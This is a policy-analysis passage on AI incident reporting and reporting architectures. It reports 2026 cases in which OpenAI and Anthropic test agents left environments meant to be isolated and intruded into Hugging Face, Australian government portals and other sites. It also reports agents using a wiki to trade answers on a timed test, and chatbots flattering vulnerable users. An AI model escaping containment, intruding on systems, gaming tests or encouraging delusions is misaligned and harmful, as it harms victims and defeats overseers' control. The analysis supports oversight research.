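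Forwarding a report adds risk, since each extra recipient may leak it. If each office that held a report had a 1% chance of leaking it before a repair was ready, and leaks were independent, the chance of a leak would be about 2% with two recipients and about 25% with 27 national teams and ENISA. The 1% figure is invented, but the increase in risk explains why security specialists often prefer to tell few people until a repair exists.

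Repairs can also reveal a flaw before it is announced. In 2017 researchers told Intel and other chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, two serious sets of flaws in computer processors, and the companies involved planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. But outside specialists noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, and press reports and speculation led the companies to bring the announcement forward to 3 January. Several operating system suppliers were still working towards the later date.

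No reports of mass exploitation followed, so the early disclosure seems to have led to hurried work more than to break-ins. The clues came from work on the repairs, not from a report to an authority, so the case is not evidence against central reporting in particular. Today's Cyber Resilience Act would not have required a notice beforehand either, since nobody knew of attackers using the flaws.

A central body can reduce these risks by collecting less at first. To match two reports, an analyst mainly needs the product, its version, the date and the general kind of failure. Details that would help an attacker can stay with the national authority or the supplier until a repair is ready, much as the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter exception allows. The body can also record every search and limit which fields each member of staff can see. The ESAs' requirements, for example, give each user only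 the access their job requires.

When a report withholds details, an analyst may miss its resemblance to another case. A description such as "security incident in office software" would match almost everything. The model's name and exact version would usually help the analyst much more than that, while revealing much less to an attacker than the full technical description.

Many AI incident reports need little of this protection. A report that a model confuses milligrams with micrograms is of almost no use to an attacker, although the hospital should remove any patient data it may contain. A report explaining how someone bypassed a model's safeguards is closer to a report of an unrepaired software flaw, and the same caution makes sense until the developer has fixed the problem.

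## AI incidents from 2023 to 2026 and who recognised the pattern

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into outside organisations' computers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. The companies and the Australian government have since published enough dates to show that knowledge of these intrusions spread mainly through public announcements and the press, and that official reporting channels played little part. Two other groups of incidents, the sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok and the deaths and delusions linked to chatbots, suggest that recognition is much faster when strangers can see the harm.

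### One disclosure leads to another

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack had begun on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. An internal monitor at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July. The next day the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

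When OpenAI wrote on 17 July, each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had traces of the break-in, and OpenAI had the agents' own records. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research later studied about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of those agents had joined the attack. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. No public authority had access to these records. At best, an authority could have asked every large developer to search its own records.

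OpenAI's public admission had much the same effect on at least one competitor. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the admission as the reason for the company's own search, which moved quickly:

- On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing its test records, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day.
- By 24 July it had identified three intrusions among the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.
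- On 27 July it notified its testing partner and the organisations concerned.
- On 30 July it published its account.

The oldest of the intrusions dated from April and had gone unrecognised for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Finding the intrusions took two days, and telling the victims and the public took another six. A faster reporting route could have shortened only those six days.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one case, a model had put malicious code on a public software registry. The registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. This happened before Anthropic's search, possibly months before (the company does not date each case), but nobody seems to have traced the code to an AI test.

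Whether the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions had a common cause in the sense used here is debatable. Anthropic called its cases mainly an operational failure, because it and its partner had wrongly believed that the test machines had no internet connection. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had broken out of an environment meant to be isolated. But neither company was watching its tests closely enough to notice in time, and a developer that learned of one case had good reason to check for the other. Google disclosed similar cases in September, after the other two announcements, though the order alone does not prove that they prompted it.

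### Volunteers match the traces

Public announcements work as warnings only if the company makes them. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used a German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the story appeared, although unnamed employees said they had known of it for weeks. Reuters also cited four people who described internal resistance to a wider inquiry, including from legal advisers. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

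Outsiders then did the matching. Within hours of the Reuters story, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing other websites where the agents had posted. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases. By 10 September, his volunteer group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents had edited close to 30 times between May and July (Fortune, 2026).

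Other investigators matched identical strings of data, similar usernames, or questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Their counts differed, but everyone Reuters spoke to put the number of sites above ten. Most lists included link-shortening services run by universities in the United States and Canada. The volunteers recognised the pattern because they had the original text from several sites, and no site owner could have done so from one set of strange edits. A quarterly summary like those EU countries send ENISA, with a heading such as "unauthorised edits to a website", would have left out every detail the volunteers used.

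The table compares these discoveries with a further one in Australia.

| What someone recognised | Who recognised it | Apparent trigger | Time since the activity began |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own discovery | About 8 days |
| The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI | An internal alert, three days after Hugging Face's announcement | About 12 days |
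| Claude models had entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic | OpenAI's announcement | About three months |
| OpenAI's models had been active on four Australian bodies' sites | OpenAI | A review that followed the Hugging Face intrusion | Nearly two months |
| Agents had also posted on more than ten other websites | Volunteers | The Reuters story | About four months |

None of the published accounts mentions an alert from a public authority as the trigger. This is limited evidence against official channels, because most of the reporting duties described earlier had not begun or did not clearly cover these events, leaving few official alternatives to public announcements. A confidential warning between governments might also not appear in what companies publish. The cases do show that a public announcement can reach people whom no official would have thought to notify, including a rival's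 security staff and a hobbyist with a search tool.

They also show how little information a reporting system could get from victims alone. Of the organisations whose systems the agents entered in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases above, only Hugging Face is publicly known to have noticed before the developer contacted it. If the others did not know that anything had happened, they could not have reported it, regardless of where the law required them to send reports.

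### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The intrusion into an Australian government website is the best-documented case of word of an AI incident passing from a developer to a national authority. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that the agency Services Australia runs.

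| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | An OpenAI agent gets into the portal while researching medical spending |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
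| 14 September | After a weekend, staff begin testing whether the weakness is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
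| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports the two contacts with the Signals Directorate and OpenAI, and dates the intrusion to 18 June, US time.

The announcement came 97 days after the intrusion. OpenAI accounts for the first 83 days (86%) and the government for the other 14. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after 54 days, and the email followed 29 days later. The news then took nine days to reach the centre of government and five more to reach the public.

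The division is rough. OpenAI may have found the incident a little before 12 August, and Services Australia also had its own server records during the first 54 days, in which it could in principle have spotted the agent. But the traffic may not have looked suspicious. Bot Mutiny reports that The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined old versions of the portal and found that it had allowed guest access since March 2025. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was still unclear whether the event counted as a hack.

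A reporting deadline could have removed much of the 29 days. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of 12 August, the EU's limit for most serious incidents with high-risk systems, its notice would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by 26 days, to 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, which ended only because the Hugging Face intrusion had led OpenAI to review its past tests.

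OpenAI says it waited so that it could give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Despite the long wait, the first notice was inaccurate. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. Its public statement less than three weeks later, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Laws that let companies file an incomplete report early and correct it later seem well suited to this kind of investigation.

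The choice of inbox caused less delay than the political reaction might suggest. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese called the manner of notification "unacceptable". The email went unread for about 36 hours, but over the following week, officials who had read it did not tell the bodies responsible for AI safety and for coordinating the national response. In the government's own review, PM&C found that procedures designed for malicious attacks did not suit an event of this kind, and that officials' uncertainty about whether it was new kept them from considering its wider importance early on. PM&C also judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

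Better forwarding could have saved most of those nine days. Under the American rule that an agency must pass a cyber report to CISA within 24 hours, counted from when staff read the email, the national coordinator would have known by about 12 September, still 85 days after the intrusion.

The case also shows what can happen when a company notifies each victim separately. By mid-August, OpenAI's review had found activity affecting four Australian bodies. It told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI says the activity at the institute did not meet its disclosure thresholds, which it has not published, because the access seemed consistent with what was open to the public. For six weeks, only OpenAI could see that its models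 had been active on four government sites in two states and at federal level. If it had sent a single report naming all four to a national AI body, that body would have known this on the day the report arrived.

The count rose above four on 2 October, when OpenAI disclosed an intrusion at another government agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Four days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted that it had mishandled the affair, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

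Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, rather than a government, connected the incidents across borders. It found that agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian health institute and two American sites in May and June. Bot Mutiny also reports that the lab found attempts against a US Education Department site and Library and Archives Canada, and that officials in both countries saw no sign that the agents had got in. OpenAI told The Record that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. It is still unclear whether any of the activity was part of the same episode as the Medicare intrusion.

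### The AI Office and a disputed duty

In the EU, OpenAI sent a report to the AI Office, the central recipient of reports under Article 55 of the AI Act. By mid-October, the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

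The companies may have had no obligations to the Office. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in which the agents escaped. One reply is that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the agents reached real systems. But the Act's definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which fits an accident poorly. A better argument may be that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. That wording would have little effect if the exemption covered every event before release.

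Even if the exemption does not apply, someone must show that the event caused one of the harms in the definition of a serious incident. A stolen database might qualify, depending on what it held and what happened to its owner, while a few odd edits to a wiki probably would not. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol, has since gone on sale. If the exemption depends on the release date, behaviour that was exempt before release could be reportable afterwards.

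The dispute matters for detection because developers often first discover dangerous behaviour during testing. If testing is exempt, the AI Office will depend on what companies choose to tell it about testing. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission also could not fine a developer for breaking it until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's announcement.

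The planned investigations might establish when each company knew of each intrusion and when it told the AI Office. They would provide less evidence on whether central reporting speeds up recognition, because both companies had already told the public by the time of the Commission's reported questions. Better evidence would be a case in which the Office recognised a pattern from confidential reports and warned other developers before the press did, but no such case is publicly known.

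### Grok's images were public from the start

In late December 2025, the social network X added a feature that let people edit pictures with Grok, its built-in chatbot. Users began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs that others had posted. Grok published the results as public replies under its own name, so the images were visible without any reporting system. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

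| Date in January 2026 | What authorities and the company did |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers referred the images to prosecutors, and India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to respond |
| 3 January | Malaysia's communications regulator said it was investigating |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British regulator, said it had urgently contacted X |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok |
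| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation, and X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes |
| 26 January | The Commission opened a formal investigation under its law on online platforms |

The first governments acted within about ten days of the feature's release. The system's name was on every image and anyone could count the replies, so they did not have to wait for the developer to file anything or for a central body to match reports. Each authority used powers it already had under national or EU law, and the countries with the strongest objections could block the service without waiting for the rest. As with the grounding of the 737 MAX, national independence helped once everyone could see the evidence.

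In August 2025 The Verge reported that a new Grok feature had produced nude images of the singer Taylor Swift without an explicit request for nudity, and consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate. Officials who acted in January could therefore have acted sooner. The number of public images probably influenced them more than the discovery that Grok could make such pictures.

Even in this case, recognition depended on where people used Grok. Images made in its separate app and website did not appear as replies on X. Researchers learned about some of them, including more explicit ones, from links that users had shared or search engines had indexed. The number of public replies is a poor measure of how many images people made and kept to themselves.

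### Conversations that nobody else could read

Harm from private chatbot conversations is much harder to connect to similar cases. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a character on the app Chai. His widow had found the messages and believed he would still be alive without them. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the case a serious precedent, but no authority in another country had a duty to check whether something similar had happened there.

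Later cases reached the public mainly through lawsuits:

| Case | Death | When it became widely known | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in Belgium, Chai | Early 2023 | March 2023 | His widow spoke to a newspaper |
| Girl of 13 in Colorado, Character.AI | November 2023 | September 2025 | Her parents sued |
| Boy of 14 in Florida, Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | His mother sued |
| Boy of 16 in California, ChatGPT | April 2025 | August 2025 | His parents sued |

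The girl in Colorado died before the boy in Florida, but her case became widely known almost a year after his. Anyone who counted public reports in 2024 would have missed her death. Her family had to find the conversations, suspect a link and decide to go to court, which takes much longer than filling in a form.

Some specialists suspected a pattern before anyone had assembled many cases. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. That August the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial arguing that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He based his argument on how such conversations work rather than on a series of patients.

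Journalists, families and lawyers assembled most of the cases. *Rolling Stone*, Futurism and *The New York Times* published accounts of chatbot users with delusions in May and June 2025. Étienne Brisson, a Canadian whose relative had gone through such an episode, started a support group that collected others' stories. Lawyers for the mother in Florida later brought other cases, and in November 2025 they helped file seven lawsuits against OpenAI on one day. That month *The New York Times* reported that it had found nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died.

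American officials then took an interest. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for such harm. In December a group of attorneys general wrote to the industry about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and cited several deaths.

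The FTC had received relevant complaints before the press took up the subject. *Wired* obtained 200 complaints about ChatGPT sent to the agency by August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but a handful described delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. A mother in Utah had complained about her son's delusions on 13 March 2025, around seven weeks before the *Rolling Stone* article. The dated complaints were already in one national database, but the agency seems not to have connected them before journalists did. Pooling the complaints did not help until somebody searched them for the pattern. This is a small example, and a handful among 200 is easy to overlook, but it is the closest these cases come to a direct test of pooling.

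OpenAI could have searched a much larger collection. According to *The New York Times*, its leaders received a series of strange emails in March 2025 from people who described extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. In October the company produced figures that no newspaper, court or regulator could have produced. It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively.

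They do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. At the world's average rate, roughly 70,000 of any 800 million people die by suicide each year, and many of them will now have used a chatbot. A few dozen cases cannot show whether the rate is higher among users, just as a collection of side effect reports cannot give a drug's risk. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the death in California. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, so those cases did not decide the question of cause.

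The known cases are also a skewed sample. Most come from the United States, where families can find specialist lawyers and court filings are public. A similar death in a country with neither might never appear in an English-language database. Starting in July 2027, a California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will be able to track the number of referrals over time, but the reports won't include the details an analyst would need to link two cases.

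These deaths also don't share a single technical cause. Chai, Character.AI and ChatGPT used different models, but the cases are alike in how the products responded to vulnerable people. An April 2025 update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering may have made some of the later cases worse, but it cannot explain a death in 2023 or 2024.

None of the well-known incidents of these years was the kind that central reporting is mainly meant to catch, in which one faulty model causes harm through several companies' products. Such failures may have been rare, or they may have gone unrecognised, and the public cases don't show which. The Belgian case came closer than most, because Chai's chatbot ran on a modified version of GPT-J, a model that anyone could download and build into a product. GPT-J's makers had no list of the companies that had done so, and nobody seems to have checked whether other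 apps built on it had also harmed their users.

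## Proposed architectures tested on a shared-model failure

There is no well-documented public case of a shared-model failure, so anyone comparing designs for AI incident reporting has to use an invented one. In the earlier example, a developer's update makes a foundation model miss the word "not". The fault injures hospital patients, distorts hiring and misleads users of the developer's own chatbot. Most proposals focus on who should report and which events count, and cover in less detail who would compare reports on such different products.

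### Who should report

In CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) would require companies to report certain incidents, encourage voluntary reports of others, and let the public and journalists file reports. They argue that any one of these three channels alone leaves gaps. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare, for example, missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They would also create an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents. In the shared-model failure, the public channel would matter most for the chatbot users in California and Australia, whose cases no company would have to report.

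Wei and Heim weigh the options without choosing a single design, but their evidence also supports using several reporting channels. Air traffic staff supply 7% of American reports of aircraft hitting wildlife and add details to another 7% that other sources also report. Voluntary reporting is less dependable. When the US railway regulator copied NASA's confidential aviation reporting scheme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

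Other proposals build on existing institutions. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes sending reports of AI failures in medical devices to the drug regulator and those in aviation to NASA, with cross-references for other agencies. This would save money, but the hospital and hiring reports would start in separate files, and someone would have to suspect a connection before cross-referencing them. Reporting would also begin with a narrow list of severe events, which might exclude the hiring cases.

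The California frontier policy report favours adverse event reporting partly because regulators don't have to specify the harms in advance. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies would face a reporting burden only when something went wrong, and that the paperwork could depend on how serious the event was. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposes a voluntary national hub for the United States.

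Researchers could also report a fault before it harms anyone. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports of flaws in general-purpose models, legal protection for the people who find the flaws, and a way to pass the reports to every company affected. A researcher who reported the missing "not" on the second day could save the Portuguese patient, but that depends on someone happening to test for it.

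The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, already has an agreement for sharing information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement could help if two developers' models had the same weakness. But hospitals and small software vendors would have most of the evidence in this example, and they do not belong to the Forum.

### When reports should prompt action

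Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. In their test on ten incidents, the criteria led to escalation in five cases, an alert in two and no action in three. The fourth criterion is the most relevant here because it allows incidents with the same root cause to count as one, so three minor failures could together justify a response that none would justify alone.

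The difficulty is that someone must already know or suspect the cause. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a summary of the work, Gomez and Machado accept that recognising such patterns requires shared definitions, compatible data formats and data-sharing agreements. Even those would not always be enough. The test included one group of Russian influence campaigns that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered, and that the developers' own data would not have revealed.

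Gomez and colleagues also suggest monitoring continuing harms against a set tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. Some fraud occurs every week, so a bank raises an alarm only when losses exceed their normal range. The vendor of the hiring tool could track how often applicants with career breaks reach a shortlist. If the rate fell from its usual 30% to 12% after the update, the vendor might notice within a week. The German employer in the example took 40 days, and changing where companies send reports could not shorten that delay.

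This is probably the most useful proposal for a silent fault, but it needs a reliable baseline and agreed categories of harm, which mostly do not exist yet. Analysts also need to know how often people use each product because, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out, raw incident counts do not show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used.

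### Five arrangements compared

The table adds a fifth arrangement, the "lead authority", to the four described at the start. Each foundation model has one office that is responsible for it and receives all reports about products built on it. EU drug regulators divide up substances in a similar way, and aviation gives comparable responsibility to the state of design.

| Arrangement | Who could first see the pattern | What could block it | Main cost |
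|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities first, with forwarding | The central body, once enough reports arrive | Slow forwarding, or summaries that omit the model | Staff in every country, and delay |
| One central body | The central body | Poor translation, or companies that distrust a distant office | A new office, new laws and a well-protected database |
| Simultaneous filing | The central body, or a national authority with several cases | Each office assuming that the other will act | A shared platform, and two offices reading each report |
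| Distributed analysis | The coordinating centre, when it runs the right query | Suppressed small counts, or files that do not match | Converting every authority's records to one format |
| One lead authority per model | The lead authority | Reports that do not identify the model | Uneven workloads, and transfers when a product changes model |

To see how long each arrangement takes, suppose that every European case is reportable, each country has one AI authority, and every report names the model and its version. Reports arrive from Sweden on day 12, Portugal on day 20, Poland on day 26, Germany on day 55 and Spain on day 60. An analyst recognises the pattern after comparing three reports that name the same version and cover at least two products.

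The working times come from the earlier hypothetical timetable: five days to read a report, 40 to forward it and ten to match it with others. Under distributed analysis, the centre counts reports by model version every seven days, and analysts then need the same ten days to compare the cases. The last two columns show variations in which the fault affects only Polish or the developer reports nothing.

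| Arrangement | Original case | Polish only | Silent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National first, 40 days to forward | Day 81 | Day 41 | Day 110 |
| National first, one day to forward | Day 42 | Day 41 | Day 71 |
| One central body | Day 41 | Day 41 | Day 70 |
| Simultaneous filing | Day 41 | Day 41 | Day 70 |
| Distributed analysis | Day 45 | Day 41 | Day 73 |
| One lead authority per model | Day 41 | Day 41 | Day 70 |

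In the original case, each of the five national authorities has one report, so none can see the pattern alone. The hospital tool's vendor could connect the Portuguese and Polish injuries, but it would have reason to blame its own product. The developer would know about the Swedish chatbot users and possibly nothing else. The central body would be the first to have both hospital cases and a chatbot case, and the hiring reports would arrive later and confirm the pattern.

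If national bodies forward reports promptly, nearly all of the difference between national and central reporting disappears. But every date in the table depends on the reports naming the model. If they didn't, the central body would have little reason to connect them.

On these assumptions, simultaneous filing is no faster than filing with one central body. Its advantage is that the Portuguese authority can question the hospital and inspect the product while the central body looks for similar cases. The two offices would need a rule about which of them contacts the vendor. Otherwise, the vendor might receive two sets of questions and no clear instruction.

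Distributed analysis works almost as well if the centre runs the count routinely and sees every result. If each authority suppressed small counts, the centre would never see these cases, because no country has more than one. A query about wrong doses would also miss the hiring cases, so the centre would have to search by model rather than by type of harm.

A lead authority would know the model well and could ask for the developer's record of updates. But a hospital that does not know which model its product uses cannot tell which authority is responsible, and some products switch between several models. Europe's data protection law uses lead authorities for companies that operate across borders, and critics say Ireland became a bottleneck because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Giving all the largest models to the AI Office would avoid such a bottleneck,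 but the arrangement would then be close to a single central body.

### One language, and a silent developer

In the first variation, the update damages only the model's Polish, and the reports of days 12, 20 and 26 all come from Poland. The Polish authority can match them without waiting for forwarding, even if that takes 40 days. It can also read the original complaints, which a central analyst might see only in translation. Under current EU rules, however, these reports would go to a medical device authority, a market surveillance authority and the AI Office, so even a purely Polish failure could go unnoticed.

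A Polish-language product may also have users in Ireland and Germany, whose authorities would each see one odd case. A central body could find these cases if the reporting form recorded the language the product was working in as well as the country.

In the second variation, the developer neither reports the Swedish chatbot cases nor answers questions. The central body then has no evidence from a second product until the German hiring report on day 55, and it recognises the pattern on day 70 instead of day 41. A public reporting channel could recover most of the lost time. If a Swedish patient's doctor filed a report on day 30 and an official worked out which model version was involved, the central body could match the cases on day 45.

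Gomez and colleagues argue that developers usually see a hazard first but have the least institutional incentive to report it, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory. The wording of the duty also affects what gets reported. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023) of American data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies had stayed silent even when thieves also took the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

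Penalties may lead companies to keep fewer records. Wei and Heim note that companies may do this if they expect lawyers to use the records against them. A developer that stayed silent and kept poor records would be harder to investigate than one that reported late. Laws could protect an honest early report from use in court while still punishing a company that concealed an incident. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

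### The minimum data for a match

A central body could match the cases with fairly little information:

| Item | Who has it | What it helps an analyst do |
|---|---|---|
| Model, exact version and hosting platform | The developer, and the vendor if it keeps records | Connect products from different companies |
| Date of the latest change to the model | The developer | Check whether the failures began after an update |
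| Instructions, filters and other modifications | The vendor and the deployer | Separate a faulty model from a faulty product |
| Symptom code | The vendor, after testing the product | Connect the same error across different harms |
| Duplicate key | The office or platform that first receives the report | Avoid counting one case several times |
| Country and language of use | The deployer | Find a fault that affects only some users |

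Existing collections often don't record the model version. A list of the AI Incident Database's main fields in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) includes the alleged developer and deployer but not the version. The template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues is a better starting point because it includes the model's name, its version and how the deployer configured it.

A symptom code would describe the model's mistake, such as "ignored a negation" or "confused two units", separately from the harm, because the same mistake can lead to one person being poisoned and another losing a job. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes grouping repeated incidents as "variants", but only if they involve the same systems and similar harms, so the hospital and hiring cases would not belong together. Most hospital staff could not choose the right code, so they could leave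 it blank in the first report until the vendor had tested the product.

The duplicate key could be a number that stays with every copy of a report. Separate reports from a doctor and a vendor about the same patient are harder to recognise as duplicates. For those, the platform could compare the product, date and hospital, and flag likely matches for an official to check.

Vendors cannot report a version they do not know, so developers could attach a version code to every answer, which the vendor's software would store automatically. This fits Dixon and Frase's suggestion that governments explore automatic data collection. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) goes further, proposing tools that would let agents gather information and file reports themselves. Agents might notice failures that people miss, but they could also produce many worthless reports, so the proposal includes filters.

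### How a warning reaches deployers

Once the central body recognises the fault, the warning has to pass from the developer to the vendors and then to the hospitals and employers. If this takes five days, as in the earlier timetable, the hiring tool's customers would be warned on day 46 under central reporting. Spanish employers would learn of the problem two weeks before their own report was due. With 40-day forwarding, the warning would arrive on day 86, after all five reports.

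A useful warning would name the affected versions and platforms, describe the symptom and include a few test questions. A hospital could then check whether its product ignored "not" in a sample note, even if the vendor was slow to reply. The hospital would also need to know whether to stop using the product, restore an earlier version or add a manual check.

The central body cannot rely on a silent developer to contact its customers, so it would need a register of which products use which models, similar to the record of technology suppliers that EU banks must keep. Direct warnings are possible on a large scale in cybersecurity. Gailmard and colleagues report that a CISA pilot notified more than 7,600 organisations of weaknesses in their systems. But CISA can find many vulnerable systems by scanning the internet, whereas a foundation model inside a hospital product usually cannot be detected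 from outside. For models that anyone can download, a public announcement may be the only way to reach everyone.

### Objections to central reporting

Governments may not want a foreign office to receive reports about their hospitals. Simultaneous filing partly addresses this concern because the national authority keeps its copy and its powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes a more cautious approach, generally requiring countries to have a national reporting system before they join the international one, which lets each country filter what it sends. For AI, this filtering could discard the weak evidence needed to detect a fault whose cases are scattered across countries, so countries would do better to send a short record of every case and keep the details at home.

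Vendors may also want to keep their choice of model secret from competitors, but the central body doesn't need to publish it. Developers could even give each model version a random code, so that analysts could see that two products shared a model before knowing which one. Someone would have to reveal the model's name to warn other users, but only after the analysts had found a reason to do so.

Sharing the fields in the table raises less of a privacy concern than sharing full medical notes, because none of the fields requires a patient's name. A report of one death in a small town could still identify the patient, so the central record might give only the country and week, with the national authority keeping the exact date and hospital.

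Overload is harder to avoid. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad reporting criteria can bury serious cases under minor ones, but a narrow definition would exclude many early signs. A short form with automatic matching would help, since officials would read a minor report closely only if others resembled it. If authorities used a language model to sort the reports and it shared the fault, it might also overlook "not" in them, so they should test any such tool on known cases and have people read a random sample.

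A single office can fail, be broken into or miss something. National copies protect the records, as EU financial supervisors recognised for their proposed hub, but they allow a check on the office's analysis only if someone else can search all the data. Giving a few national analysts access to the whole collection would cost little and make the office's mistakes less likely to go unnoticed.

The central body might also grow too close to the companies whose reports it needs. Wei and Heim raise this concern about copying the American aviation model, in which the regulator works closely with airlines. They add that a regulator may avoid seeking reports that would make it look bad. A body without enforcement powers would have less to hide, but it would need another authority to act on its findings. Publishing how many possible patterns it had reviewed and how long each review took would let outsiders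 notice if it became reluctant to investigate.

### What governments have agreed

Political support for sharing incident information grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, though most of it took the form of declarations.

| Initiative | Who has joined | What it requires on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway's call, 21 September | About 30 countries by early November | Nothing binding; it urges governments to share reports of serious incidents |
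| US–China incident channel, announced in September | The two governments | No public rules on what either side must report, or how soon |
| Singapore's proposed pilot, 28 October | Nobody yet | Nothing; taking part would be voluntary |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | A promise to share alerts about serious incidents, with no deadline |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Nobody, since it is an appeal | Nothing; it asks countries to agree on a framework within a year |

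The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks governments and regional organisations to strengthen "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Its third request is only that UN members "explore" creating an institution, although it is often described as a plan for an international monitoring body. The institution would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models crossed dangerous capability thresholds, but collecting incident reports is not among its listed tasks.

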